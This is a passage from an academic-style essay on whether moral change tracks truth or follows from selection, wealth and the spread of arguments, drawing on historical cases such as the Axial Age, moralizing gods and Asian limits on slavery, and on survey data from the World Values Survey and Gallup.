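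This is impressive for such a simple model, though many of the same researchers did both studies. The model predicts where large states arose but doesn't predict how well people lived in them. The Assyrian and Roman empires were very good at getting strangers to cooperate, and both enslaved people they had conquered. Turchin has also argued that religions with a universal message helped empires unite different peoples against raiders from the steppe. If so, war sometimes widened the moral circle, but mainly to include people who could help fight.

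### Foragers, farmers and fossil-fuel users

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris applies similar reasoning to values in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that how a society gets its energy determines which kinds of organisation work best, and that competition gradually favours values that suit those kinds of organisation. Foragers move around and own little, so they have little use for kings or landlords. Farming societies needed many people to do hard, repetitive work under direction, and did better when most people accepted their place. Industrial economies need educated workers who can change jobs and buy what factories make, so rigid ranks hinder them.

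Morris summarises the typical attitudes roughly as follows:

| Society | Political inequality | Inequality of wealth | Inequality between the sexes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | Bad | Bad | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Farmers | Good | Good | Good | Tolerable |
| Fossil-fuel users | Bad | Tolerable | Bad | Bad |

If the table is right, values got worse by liberal standards when farming spread and stayed worse for thousands of years, which fits Cofnas's account of how farmers displaced foragers.

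Morris's three broad types of society provide few independent tests of his theory, and there are large exceptions to it. The farmers of classical Athens gave political equality to male citizens, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were dictatorships that ran on fossil fuels. Morris can answer that liberal rivals eventually defeated or outlasted both regimes. China is harder for him to explain because it has become the world's largest manufacturer without becoming a democracy.

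In a reply in the same book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. Morris explains why farmers accepted hierarchy, but his explanation doesn't settle whether they were right to, or give a reason to prefer modern values to those of a medieval lord. Korsgaard also doubts that people could go on valuing equality if they believed they did so only because it suited their economy.

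### Safety and surplus

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give competition a very different role in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They want to explain inclusive morality, which grants moral standing to outsiders and to beings that cannot cooperate or retaliate. They argue that evolution gave people a flexible moral psychology that responds to signs of danger. When people grow up among infectious disease, violent neighbours and scarce resources, they tend to become suspicious of outsiders. When threats are low and resources are plentiful, they can extend their concern more widely. Buchanan and Powell compare this flexibility to that of water fleas, which grow protective spines only if they detect chemicals from a predator.

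On this account, safety and wealth make inclusive morality possible but don't produce it automatically. People still have to question their norms, argue for better ones and build institutions to protect them. Progress can also reverse, because real threats return or because leaders invent them. A propagandist who describes a minority as vermin or a source of disease imitates the signs of danger that make people hostile.

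A selection account explains a value by how it helps a group compete. Buchanan and Powell think inclusive morality appears when competition eases, and it may give the group no advantage. If rivalry between groups intensifies, selection should favour loyalty and cooperation within the group, and perhaps wider rights if they produce better soldiers and workers. Buchanan and Powell would instead expect concern for outsiders to shrink.

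The history of abolition doesn't fit their theory neatly. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, in the middle of a long war with Napoleon, who had recently threatened to invade. But Britain was rich for its time, and enslaved Africans were not the enemy, so the theory may only require that people feel safe from the group in question. The theory would be more convincing if its defenders stated in advance how safe and rich a society has to be. Factory farming also spread in the safest and richest societies in history, so surplus can increase harm to the powerless as well as concern for them.

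### Whether weaker selection has set values adrift

Robin Hanson agrees that modern values flourished as competition eased, but he thinks this is a disaster. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay suited to their circumstances only if there are many of them and the badly suited ones fail. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed some of them. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, cultures rarely die, and activists change norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival. Businesses still compete, so technology keeps improving, but nothing corrects mistakes in the norms everybody shares.

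His main example is low fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would eventually replace today's majority. As a rough illustration, a group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would number about 13 billion after 300 years.

Hanson suspects that people are also returning to foragers' habits now that the pressures that made them farmers have relaxed. He links this to more democracy, leisure and travel, and to less war, religion and self-control. If he is right, the recent liberal shift is evidence against the selection explanation, because liberal values would have spread as a result of selection weakening rather than favouring them.

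Much of this list looks like moral progress to anyone who holds liberal values. Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean that a culture will tend to disappear, not that its members are wrong or badly off. He argues that this still matters because a culture that disappears cannot achieve anything else it cares about. That is a good reason to worry about survival, but not to adopt whatever values survive best. The possible remedies he mentions include more poverty, war and disease, though he acknowledges that their costs would be severe.

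Hanson's forecast also assumes that children keep their parents' values. A culture with few children can last if it wins converts, and a fast-growing religious minority may lose more of its young people as it becomes larger and less isolated. People can also notice a problem and deliberately change course, as the fishers of Alanya did. Low fertility is harder to fix, because parents bear most of the burden of raising children while everyone shares the benefits, and government efforts to raise birth rates have had limited success. Hanson is probably right that competition no longer corrects such mistakes reliably, but he gives less reason to think that we should want war and famine to correct them again.

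### When success and correctness coincide

A norm's success is good evidence in its favour when the norm solves a cooperation problem and benefits everyone involved. The fishing rules in Alanya are an example, since the same fishers bore the burdens and enjoyed the gains. Such norms are good by the standards of most moral theories, so realists and antirealists can both count their spread as progress.

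A value can help a group succeed without being correct if the group gains by harming others. The Turkana, who herd cattle in northern Kenya, have norms against cowardice that let them assemble raiding parties of several hundred men without any central command. Turkana rarely kill one another, but raids between ethnic groups account for about half of all deaths among their men. The norms solve a cooperation problem for each group but make life more dangerous for all of them. Plantation slavery likewise enriched the societies that ran it, but the enslaved people it harmed had no share in the wealth.

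High fertility can spread a society's norms while lowering average wellbeing, even if nobody exploits anyone. Suppose two societies have 1,000 people each, with an average wellbeing of 4 in one and 8 in the other. The less happy society doubles in size, while the happier one grows by 20%. Average wellbeing across both falls from 6 to 5.5, although no one's life has got worse. A total utilitarian might still approve, because total wellbeing has risen from 12,000 to 17,600.

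How a norm spreads is a clue to its quality. Victory in war shows only that a norm helped people fight. Migration is better evidence, because people usually move where they expect to live better, and rulers who need workers have a reason to treat them well enough to stay. But migration is weaker evidence where there was slavery, because enslaved people could not leave and the wealth they produced attracted free migrants.

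Many liberal reforms plausibly helped the societies that adopted them. Schooling for girls and equality before the law, for example, let more people use their talents. Selection between societies explains much less about the care of severely disabled people or laws against cruelty to animals, which give a society little advantage over its rivals.

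## Whether separate civilizations reached the same norms on their own

Most countries that liberalized in the last two centuries copied one another or gave in to pressure, so they are weak evidence about whether societies reach liberal values independently. Earlier history is a better test because China, India and the Mediterranean developed for long periods with only occasional contact, and the civilizations of the Americas developed with almost no contact with any of them.

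### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented patterns he had found in the marriage customs of some 350 peoples at a meeting in London. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of these peoples had taken their customs from a common source. Ten societies that copied one source are closer to one observation than to ten, and social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

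Suppose ten countries ban a practice, and each ban is twice as likely if truth-tracking is right as if it is wrong. If the ten bans were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of truth-tracking by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if one country imposed its ban on four colonies, another inspired three neighbours to copy it, and the tenth acted alone, only three decisions were independent, and they would multiply the odds by 2³, or 8.

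Societies usually influence one another without copying completely. If every pair among *n* societies has the same correlation *r*, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent societies is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.5, ten societies are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under 2. Adding more societies therefore adds little evidence unless they are less connected.

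*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) uses simulations to show that routine adjustments for shared ancestry and borrowing can remove bias, have no effect or introduce bias, depending on what caused what. If people adopt a foreign norm after open debate, when they could easily have refused it, their choice is still some evidence that the norm appeals to people who think about it. A norm imposed on a colony by decree provides no such evidence.

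### Seven norms in sixty societies

Some norms seem nearly universal. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If it is, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property.

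They searched an archive of writings about 60 societies in six regions of the world, a sample that scholars had designed partly to reduce Galton's problem. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs about morality. Two of the researchers read each one and recorded whether it showed people treating any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, reviewed the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then settled their disagreements by discussion. In 961 of the 962 resulting moral judgements, people treated the behaviour as good. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody.

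The result is less striking than it looks, because coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The records were also patchy, showing approval of respecting property in 54 societies but of dividing disputed goods in only 9. Societies with more text in the archive tended to show more of the seven norms. Still, Curry and colleagues found no society that condemned loyalty to relatives or the return of favours, and such a society would have stood out.

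This agreement barely covers how people should treat outsiders. Under the coding rules, favouring one's own group counted as a way of helping it, and revenge counted as a form of reciprocity. A society could follow all seven norms and still enslave foreigners. Two of the norms may support slavery, since slaveholders expect deference and regard slaves as property. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed over who could own what, including "each other".

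Values that extend to outsiders vary more between societies. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist values were more prominent among groups that used money and traded with other communities. He offers only tentative evidence that trade caused the difference, but the pattern fits Haskell's idea that markets widen people's sense of responsibility. This variation also means that the norms that all societies share are mostly not the ones that changed during the last three centuries.

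### Universal ethics in the first millennium BCE

Between about 800 and 200 BCE, teachers in several parts of Eurasia proposed moral ideas with a wider scope. Confucius told his followers not to do to others what they would not want for themselves, and his later critic Mozi argued for impartial concern for everyone. In India, Buddhists and Jains taught people not to harm any living being. The biblical book of Leviticus tells Israelites to love the foreigner living among them as themselves, and the Greek writer Isocrates gave advice much like Confucius's. The philosopher Karl Jaspers named this period the Axial Age and believed that China, India and the West had gone through it independently.

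A moral realist would hope to find this sort of convergence. But few of these teachers drew the conclusions a modern reader might expect. Leviticus also allows Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring peoples and leave them to their children. Seneca, a Roman philosopher of the first century CE, owned slaves himself and told slaveholders to treat their slaves as they would want their own superiors to treat them. The golden rule can lead a slaveholder to treat his slaves more kindly without giving him any reason to free them.

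After whole states adopted universal religions, Christian, Muslim and Buddhist societies continued to accept slavery and deny women authority, and often justified both, according to Whitehouse, François and colleagues in *Was There Ever an Axial Age?* Christian writers in the later Roman Empire, for instance, preached that anyone could be saved but also quoted the Bible to argue that women and slaves were inferior.

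Jaspers also overstated how separate the regions were. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, Jewish, Greek and Zoroastrian thinkers exchanged ideas, and all three traditions drew heavily on older Egyptian, Mesopotamian and Hittite ones. Zoroastrianism, the religion of ancient Iran, also shares origins with the early religion of India. So Jaspers' five centres (China, India, Iran, Israel and Greece) probably amount to two or three independent cases.

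The evidence also counts against the idea of a single "Axial Age". *A Systematic Assessment of "Axial Age" Proposals* (Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues, 2018) checked the main claims against Seshat, a large database of past societies, and found that key "axial" traits had appeared hundreds and sometimes thousands of years before the proposed age. In Egypt, for example, people believed well before 800 BCE that everyone from farmers to the pharaoh should live justly.

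Whitehouse and colleagues looked for twelve such traits in 13 regions, including equal application of the law, limits on rulers, and the belief that rulers are not gods. The traits were most common in the two thousand years after the supposed Axial Age, and they did not all appear together. In the Mekong region of Southeast Asia and along the Niger in West Africa, the arrival of Hinduism, Buddhism or Islam coincided with more of the old style of rule.

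### Whether wealth explains the timing

Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015), in *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, argue that prosperity produced the new ascetic and moralizing teachings. They focus on three regions between about 500 and 300 BCE: the Yangtze and Yellow River valleys, the Ganges valley and the eastern Mediterranean. In each region, the energy people captured as food, fuel and other resources rose unusually fast just before the teachings emerged. In their statistical model, economic development explains the timing better than population or political complexity does. They suggest that security lets people think further ahead, which leads them to value self-control and cooperation over taking what they can.

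This is the wealth explanation applied to the ancient world. If it is right, the civilizations converged because their conditions were similar. But the evidence is thin. In *Does Affluence Lead to Asceticism?*, Turchin objects that the study treats each region as either having the new religions or not, and that it leaves out Egypt and Zoroastrianism. He adds that the energy figures come from Ian Morris, who co-wrote the study and has himself called such estimates very tentative. In Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?*, the biologist Bernard Crespi suggests that causation may run the other way, with religion helping people cooperate and so grow rich.

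*Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* tests for the effect among living people by comparing how secure people in different communities feel with how much they think their local gods care about morality. More secure communities tended to see their gods as more concerned with morality, but the estimated slope was 1.32 with a 90% interval from −1.31 to 3.96, so the true relationship could easily be zero or negative.

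Even if Baumard and colleagues are right about the timing, the teachings they explain are mainly about self-discipline and renouncing worldly pleasures. A monk could give up his own property without concluding that nobody should own slaves.

### The dispute over moralizing gods

A related debate concerns moralizing gods, who watch people and punish wrongdoing. Cheating is easier to notice in a village than in a city, where people deal with strangers. *Religion and Morality* describes the theory of Ara Norenzayan and colleagues that belief in an "eye in the sky" discouraged cheating in cities and so helped large societies to grow. If the theory is right, belief in moralizing gods should usually appear before societies become large.

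In 2019 researchers from the Seshat project reported in *Nature* that moralizing gods tended to appear only after a society's population passed about a million. They used data on more than 400 societies over 10,000 years. On this view, such beliefs helped hold together large societies that already existed, rather than helping them form.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, then found that the database had no information about moralizing gods in 490 of the 801 cases, or 61%. The original analysis had counted all of these as societies without them. Most were small societies, many without writing. In Hawaii, for example, the recorded "first appearance" of moralizing gods dated from when Europeans wrote local beliefs down. When Beheim and colleagues dropped the missing cases, or moved each first appearance back by one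 century, the result reversed, and moralizing gods appeared before the rise in social complexity.

In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, the Seshat team replied that the critics had mishandled places where moralizing gods arrived by conquest or diffusion from societies that were already complex. These cases raise Galton's problem again, because a society that got its god from another society is not independent evidence of how such beliefs arise.

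The team retracted the *Nature* paper in response to the criticism, but did not give up its conclusion. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) used an expanded database and a new method, and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. This is better evidence than the retracted analysis, but it is still limited because small societies without writing left few records of what they believed. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that missing data and unrepresentative samples affect database studies of this kind in general.

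For the question of moral progress, the order matters less than it might seem, because both versions are selection explanations.

### Limits on slavery and killing in Asia

Rulers outside Europe did sometimes restrict slavery or killing, and these cases are the most direct test of whether other civilizations were moving toward the same norms. Five of the best known are:

| Ruler and date | Likely motives | Scope | How long it lasted |
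|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoka, India, from about 260 BCE | Remorse after a war, Buddhism, holding a diverse empire together | Less conquest, less killing of animals, kindness to slaves | His dynasty fell about 50 years after his death |
| Wang Mang, China, 9 CE | Confucian ideals, weakening great landowners | No buying or selling of private slaves | Three years |
| Yongzheng emperor, China, 1723 to 1730 | Uniform law and morals, direct control of subjects | Legal freedom for several hereditary outcast groups | Permanent in law, though prejudice continued |
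| Hideyoshi, Japan, 1587 | Keeping labour at home, distrust of Europeans | No selling of Japanese abroad, no trade in people at home | Later rulers kept the ban but allowed long indentures |
| Korea, 1801 | Runaways and falling revenue, Confucian ideals | About 66,000 slaves of the palace and government offices | Permanent |

Ashoka's conscience seems to have been genuine. In an edict carved on rock, he regretted that his conquest of Kalinga, on India's east coast, had killed 100,000 people and driven 150,000 from their homes. He also reduced the slaughter of animals for his kitchen and later protected a long list of species. But he kept Kalinga and warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them. He also kept the death penalty, though he gave condemned prisoners three days' grace. When he instructed people to treat slaves and servants properly, he assumed they would go on owning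 slaves.

Wang Mang, who had seized the Chinese throne, came closer to arguing against slavery itself. He banned the slave trade, complaining that traders kept people in pens like cattle and appealing to the principle that human beings are the noblest of creatures. But owners could keep the slaves they already had, and his government enslaved the families of people who illegally cast coins. Landowners resisted the ban, and he repealed it in 12 CE.

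The Yongzheng emperor's reform mostly changed people's legal status, though it is sometimes called an abolition of slavery. It freed groups such as hereditary musicians in the north and the "fallen people" of Zhejiang from a legal rank below that of commoners. The historian Matthew Sommer links the change to a wish to hold everyone to the same standard of sexual morality, which gave these groups new duties as well as new rights. Private slavery remained legal in China until 1910.

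Hideyoshi's ban is the weakest of the five as independent evidence, because he was reacting to Portuguese merchants who were shipping Japanese people overseas. He evidently had no objection to enslaving foreigners. When he invaded Korea in the 1590s, his armies carried off tens of thousands of captives, and Japanese traders sold many of them.

Korea is the most promising case. In the seventeenth century, when perhaps 30% of Koreans were slaves, the scholar Yu Hyongwon asked how one person could be another's property when people are all the same. He wanted to gradually replace hereditary slavery with hired labour. The court freed most state slaves in 1801 on the grounds that a king should treat all his subjects as his children, and officials burned the slave registers. By then so many state slaves had run away or avoided their dues that the court was giving up relatively little. Private slavery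 remained legal until 1894, when a government under heavy Japanese influence abolished it.

None of the five measures rejected slavery as such, although Yu's argument and Wang Mang's decree both contain reasons to do so. The five cases are also not independent, because Wang Mang, the Yongzheng emperor and the Korean court all drew on the same Confucian classics, and Hideyoshi was responding to Europeans. The cases do show that people outside Europe could see something wrong in treating human beings as goods. That gives some support to truth-tracking, but each reform stopped roughly where going further would have seriously harmed the ruler or his main supporters.

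### Convergence on norms that people now condemn

Civilizations that developed separately converged most clearly on slavery, harsh rule and human sacrifice. The archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven early civilizations, including Egypt, Shang China, the Aztecs and the Incas. Whitehouse and colleagues report that he found slavery, divine kings and human sacrifice in all of them. The peoples of the Americas had been separate from those of Eurasia for more than 10,000 years, so they cannot have copied these practices from the Old World. Nearly all large farming states also put men in charge of women, though the details varied.

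Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of moral truth has to explain this agreement too. Huemer could answer that powerful men gained from these practices and had the means to enforce them. That is a good answer, but anyone who discounts the old convergence for that reason must check whether the convergence on liberal norms also served the people in power. Workers, soldiers and voters gained from those norms when they became powerful.

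He could also point out that many of the bad norms later disappeared. Human sacrifice is the best example, because several societies gave it up without modern European influence. In the Seshat data, it appears in fewer than 10% of small-scale societies, in more than 80% of mid-sized ones such as early kingdoms, and seldom in the largest states. The Shang kings of China killed thousands of captives, but the practice declined under their successors, and the state of Qin banned the killing of attendants at royal funerals in 384 BCE. Rome's senate outlawed human sacrifice in 97 BCE. The practice sometimes returned, and Ming emperors had concubines killed at imperial funerals until 1464.

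Whitehouse and colleagues explain the whole sequence by the size of societies. They argue that small groups punish bullies and share food, early kingdoms override these habits with terror, and larger states that rely on terror break up or lose wars unless they adopt fairer rules. The Incas are an exception, since they ran a very large empire with few of the fairer rules. The theory also relies partly on the retracted study of moralizing gods. But it explains convergence on both good and bad norms with a single cause, as does Morris's theory that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values.

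Truth-tracking can explain both only if we also assume that power blinds people to moral facts until something weakens the powerful. Anderson's work on slaveholders makes this assumption plausible. But if it is true, agreement reveals the truth only under certain distributions of power, which supports the weak form of default drift but not the strong one.

### How many independent cases there are

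The number of independent cases depends on how much moral change a case must include. At least two traditions, in China and the Mediterranean, gave up human sacrifice largely on their own. Two or three traditions developed universal moral teachings. Several Asian states restricted slavery, but mostly within one Confucian tradition. The full modern combination of legal equality, the abolition of slavery, mass voting and rights for women arose only once, in a connected group of societies around the North Atlantic, and spread from there.

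As with abolition, we can infer little from a single case about how likely the change was. Even if we generously count Europe, the Islamic Middle East, India and East Asia as four separate trials with one success, the standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 0.6% to 81%. The change could therefore have been extremely unlikely, or one that most civilizations would eventually make.

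A defender of default drift can also reasonably object to counting the other three as failures, because European power interrupted their separate histories in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Nobody can know whether Korea, for instance, would have gone on from freeing state slaves to freeing all slaves. But by then about two thousand years had passed since the first universal moral teachings, and in that time no large society anywhere had abolished slavery for good.

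A single case also cannot distinguish between the explanations, because their proposed causes grew together around the North Atlantic. The partial cases help a little. They suggest that people in many cultures come to object to cruelty and to the sale of human beings, but that turning those objections into law for everyone requires conditions that have come together only once.

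## Surveys and experiments on why people change their moral views

Most people who changed their moral views before the twentieth century left no account of why. Since 1981 researchers have asked people in many countries the same moral questions, and experimenters have tested whether arguments can change views and conduct. This evidence covers only a few decades, but researchers can use it to test the wealth and truth-tracking explanations more directly than they can with older history.

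### Wealth and self-expression

The main source is the World Values Survey, founded by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Every few years, its interviewers question national samples about religion, family, sex, politics and tolerance. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel 2010) places countries on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and obedience, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put order, economic security and conformity first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, trust, support for gender equality and taking part in politics. Most of what Huemer calls liberal values belongs to the second dimension.

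Inglehart and Welzel attribute the shift toward self-expression mainly to security. People who worry about survival put it first, while those who grow up taking it for granted can care more about other things. Education matters too, because modern economies need workers who use their own judgement, and such workers get used to thinking for themselves. This is the most detailed version of the wealth explanation, and it allows for reversals. Inglehart and Welzel say economic collapse reversed these changes in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression, and in most of the former Soviet states in the 1990s.

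Across 86 societies, self-expression values correlate strongly with income per person (0.81), and income statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in these values. Among 29 rich societies, the correlation is only 0.43, and income accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Escaping poverty may matter more than growing richer after that, though the correlation should be somewhat weaker among rich countries anyway because their incomes differ less.

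Here too, the effect seems to work on whole societies more than on individuals. Nationality predicts a person's values much better than income or education does, and the values of university-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from those of university-educated Germans as from those of other Americans. Values also differ with religious history, and Protestant, Catholic and Confucian countries form separate clusters.

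The World Values Survey's latest complete wave, its seventh, ran mostly from 2017 to 2022. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the two projects together interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions in those years. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to finish in 2026. Results for single countries have started to appear. For example, a 2025 survey of Greece by the research organisation diaNEOsis found more interest in politics than in the previous wave.

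### New generations or changed minds

Inglehart and Welzel expect much of the change to come from younger generations replacing older ones. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* explains that a single survey can't test this, because old and young people differ in age and in the events they lived through. Following the same people for years helps, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* did so for 11 years. It found few differences between generations, apart from a lower regard for pleasure among people born in hard times before the 1960s. But it measured broad personal values in one rich country, so it is weak evidence about attitudes to specific issues such as divorce.

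Generational replacement is too slow to explain some changes in moral views. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. About 45% of adults in 2022 were not yet adults in 1996. If all of them had supported same-sex marriage and support among older people had stayed at 27%, total support would have been only about 60%. Many people must have changed their minds. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, reach the same conclusion about American moral opinion in general.

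People can also change their minds back. By May 2026 support for same-sex marriage had slipped to 65%, and the share of Americans who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable had fallen from 71% to 62%. Most of the change came from Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% to 37% in four years, while Democrats' support did not change. The country did not get poorer during this time, so the wealth explanation does not account for the fall. Gallup points to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes, which fits the decline among Republicans, though a poll cannot establish the cause.

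The retreat extends beyond one issue. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* finds that acceptance of birth control, gambling and having a baby outside marriage fell by six to nine points in a year. Acceptance of the death penalty and of medical testing on animals also reached record lows, but many liberals would welcome those declines. Most of the behaviours remain more accepted than they were 25 years ago.

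### Whether wealth comes before the values

Robin Hanson assumed that wealth changes values more than values change wealth. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, found instead that values changed before wealth did. They had no surveys from 1900, so they used people's decade of birth to infer earlier values. For instance, they took the answers of someone born in the 1920s and interviewed in 1990 as evidence of the values of that person's youth. With answers from 476,583 people in 109 countries, they estimated how values had changed over the twentieth century.

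Secular and individualist values predicted later growth in income and secondary schooling, and tolerance of outsiders predicted later democracy, but income did not predict later changes in values. If this order is right, wealth did not start the change in values.

The method assumes that people keep the values of their youth. Ruck and colleagues checked that the gaps between birth decades stayed stable from one survey to the next. But the gaps would also stay stable if everyone became more tolerant at once, and the reconstructed history would miss that change. The American figures on same-sex marriage show that opinion can move a long way within a generation. In Ruck and colleagues' simulations, slow shifts of this kind did not harm the reconstruction, but fast ones were a bigger problem.

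Welzel tested the question differently, using changes in 49 countries. According to *Cultures and Persons*, he found that increases in wealth predicted increases in liberal values, and vice versa. He had to fill in some missing early figures by projecting each country's later trend backwards, so his result is not decisive either. The most plausible reading of the two studies is that wealth and liberal values influence each other, and the evidence is too weak to support Hanson's view that wealth explains nearly everything.

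Values may also affect institutions. Inglehart and Welzel report that self-expression values in 1990 account for over half of the variation in how far countries moved toward democracy after the Cold War, after controlling for how democratic they already were. They cite this as evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor want the vote so that they can redistribute wealth. Communist countries already had fairly equal incomes, and many of their citizens wanted freedom. Public values therefore help explain how far each country moved, but the timing depended on the collapse of Soviet power.

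### Convergence or divergence

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) concludes that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the same project's data from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries' values had grown further apart. For each of 40 questions, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, a measure of how spread out they are.

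The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about personal freedom:

| Question | Increase in spread between countries |
|---|---|
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 141% |
| Whether prostitution is justifiable | 94% |
| Whether euthanasia is justifiable | 61% |
| Whether children should learn obedience | 42% |

The set of countries changed between waves, which could produce a false trend, but the result held among countries that took part repeatedly. Most of the divergence happened early. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not grow further apart between the 2000s and the 2010s.

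Canada and Hong Kong both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over that time, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

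Countries on the same path can drift apart for decades simply because one started earlier, so a growing gap does not rule out eventual convergence. Suppose that 12% of people in one country and 2% in another accept some practice, and that in both countries the odds of acceptance (the number who accept it divided by the number who don't) increase by a factor of 1.9 each decade. After about 46 years the shares would be 72% and 28%, a gap of 44 points instead of 10. After another 46 years they would be 98% and 88%.

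Only some of the slower countries are moving the same way, which counts against the convergence claim. Jackson and Medvedev found that averages on the most divergent questions rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. Richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe, but there was no clear link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries grew more alike. Wealth is still the best single predictor of which countries share values, so the wealth explanation still holds in a weaker form, in which wealth encourages liberal values more in some cultures than in others.

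### Arguments that nearly everyone accepts

Opinion on homosexuality changed much faster than opinion on abortion, and neither security nor education explains the difference. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, offer an explanation based on the arguments available to each side. Almost everybody gives weight to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but it is mainly conservatives who give weight to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. A position has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite position. Positions with this advantage should gain support over time.

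In an example of the model, half of liberals and half of conservatives initially hold a position with an argument advantage. Each round, everyone hears an argument from one random person. People who hear an argument for the opposite view switch 10% of the time, except liberals who hold the advantaged position, who switch only 5% of the time.

1. In the first round, 2.5% of liberals switch to the position and 1.25% abandon it, so support among liberals rises to 51.25%.
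2. Among conservatives, 2.5% switch each way, so their support stays at 50%.
3. In the second round, conservatives meet slightly more supporters than opponents, and their support begins to rise too.

Conservatives follow liberals in changing their moral views, even though arguments about harm and fairness don't especially persuade them. To measure which side of an issue has the advantage in such arguments, researchers asked people which arguments could justify each side. People on opposite sides gave almost the same answers.

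Strimling and colleagues first applied the method to past data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and then published forecasts before the next results came out. They compared them with two simple alternatives:

| Forecast | Typical error, 2010 to 2018 (63 opinions) | Typical error, 2018 to 2021 (60 opinions) | Right direction by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 4.5 points | 5.4 points | 68% |
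| Past trends continue | 5.3 points | 5.4 points | 60% |
| No change | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | (none forecast) |

The forecasts made in advance only narrowly beat a forecast of no change and did no better than extending past trends. The pandemic had forced the survey online, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol also seem to have shifted opinion about race, policing and free speech. With 14 questions on those subjects excluded, the method got the direction of change right 76% of the time and beat the trend forecast. But the researchers chose which questions to exclude after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than the original test.

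Many of the questions also overlap. If the 60 questions were independent, guessing would get at least 41 right well under 1% of the time. But they cover only 21 themes, and guessing would get at least 14 of 21 right about 9% of the time, so the success is encouraging but not conclusive.

The model's forecasts run to 2030, but opinion on one of the issues where the model did best has since moved away from its forecast. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said same-sex relations are not wrong at all rose from 57% in 2018 to 62% in 2021, then fell to 55% in 2024. The model assumes that argument advantages stay fixed, so it cannot produce a lasting reversal.

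Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) got a better result in a worldwide test, reported in *Global directions of change in moral norms*. They compared argument advantages with changes in opinion on 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63. Opinion also moved faster where more people relied mainly on arguments about harm and fairness.

The clearest failed prediction concerned immigration. People judged that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favoured equal rights for legal immigrants, yet support for those rights fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration created worries that the arguments did not capture. Also contrary to prediction, acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, as did the view that letting the guilty go free is at least as bad as convicting the innocent. Anyone who takes the general trend as moral progress should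 count these cases against it.

### Truth or common ground

The model contains no moral facts. It assumes that some arguments persuade nearly everyone and that some people are unmoved by appeals to authority, loyalty and purity. If everyone cared about purity and only some people cared about fairness, society would move toward purity under the same equations. So although a predictable trend is evidence that moral change is not purely contingent, it does not show that opinion is approaching the truth.

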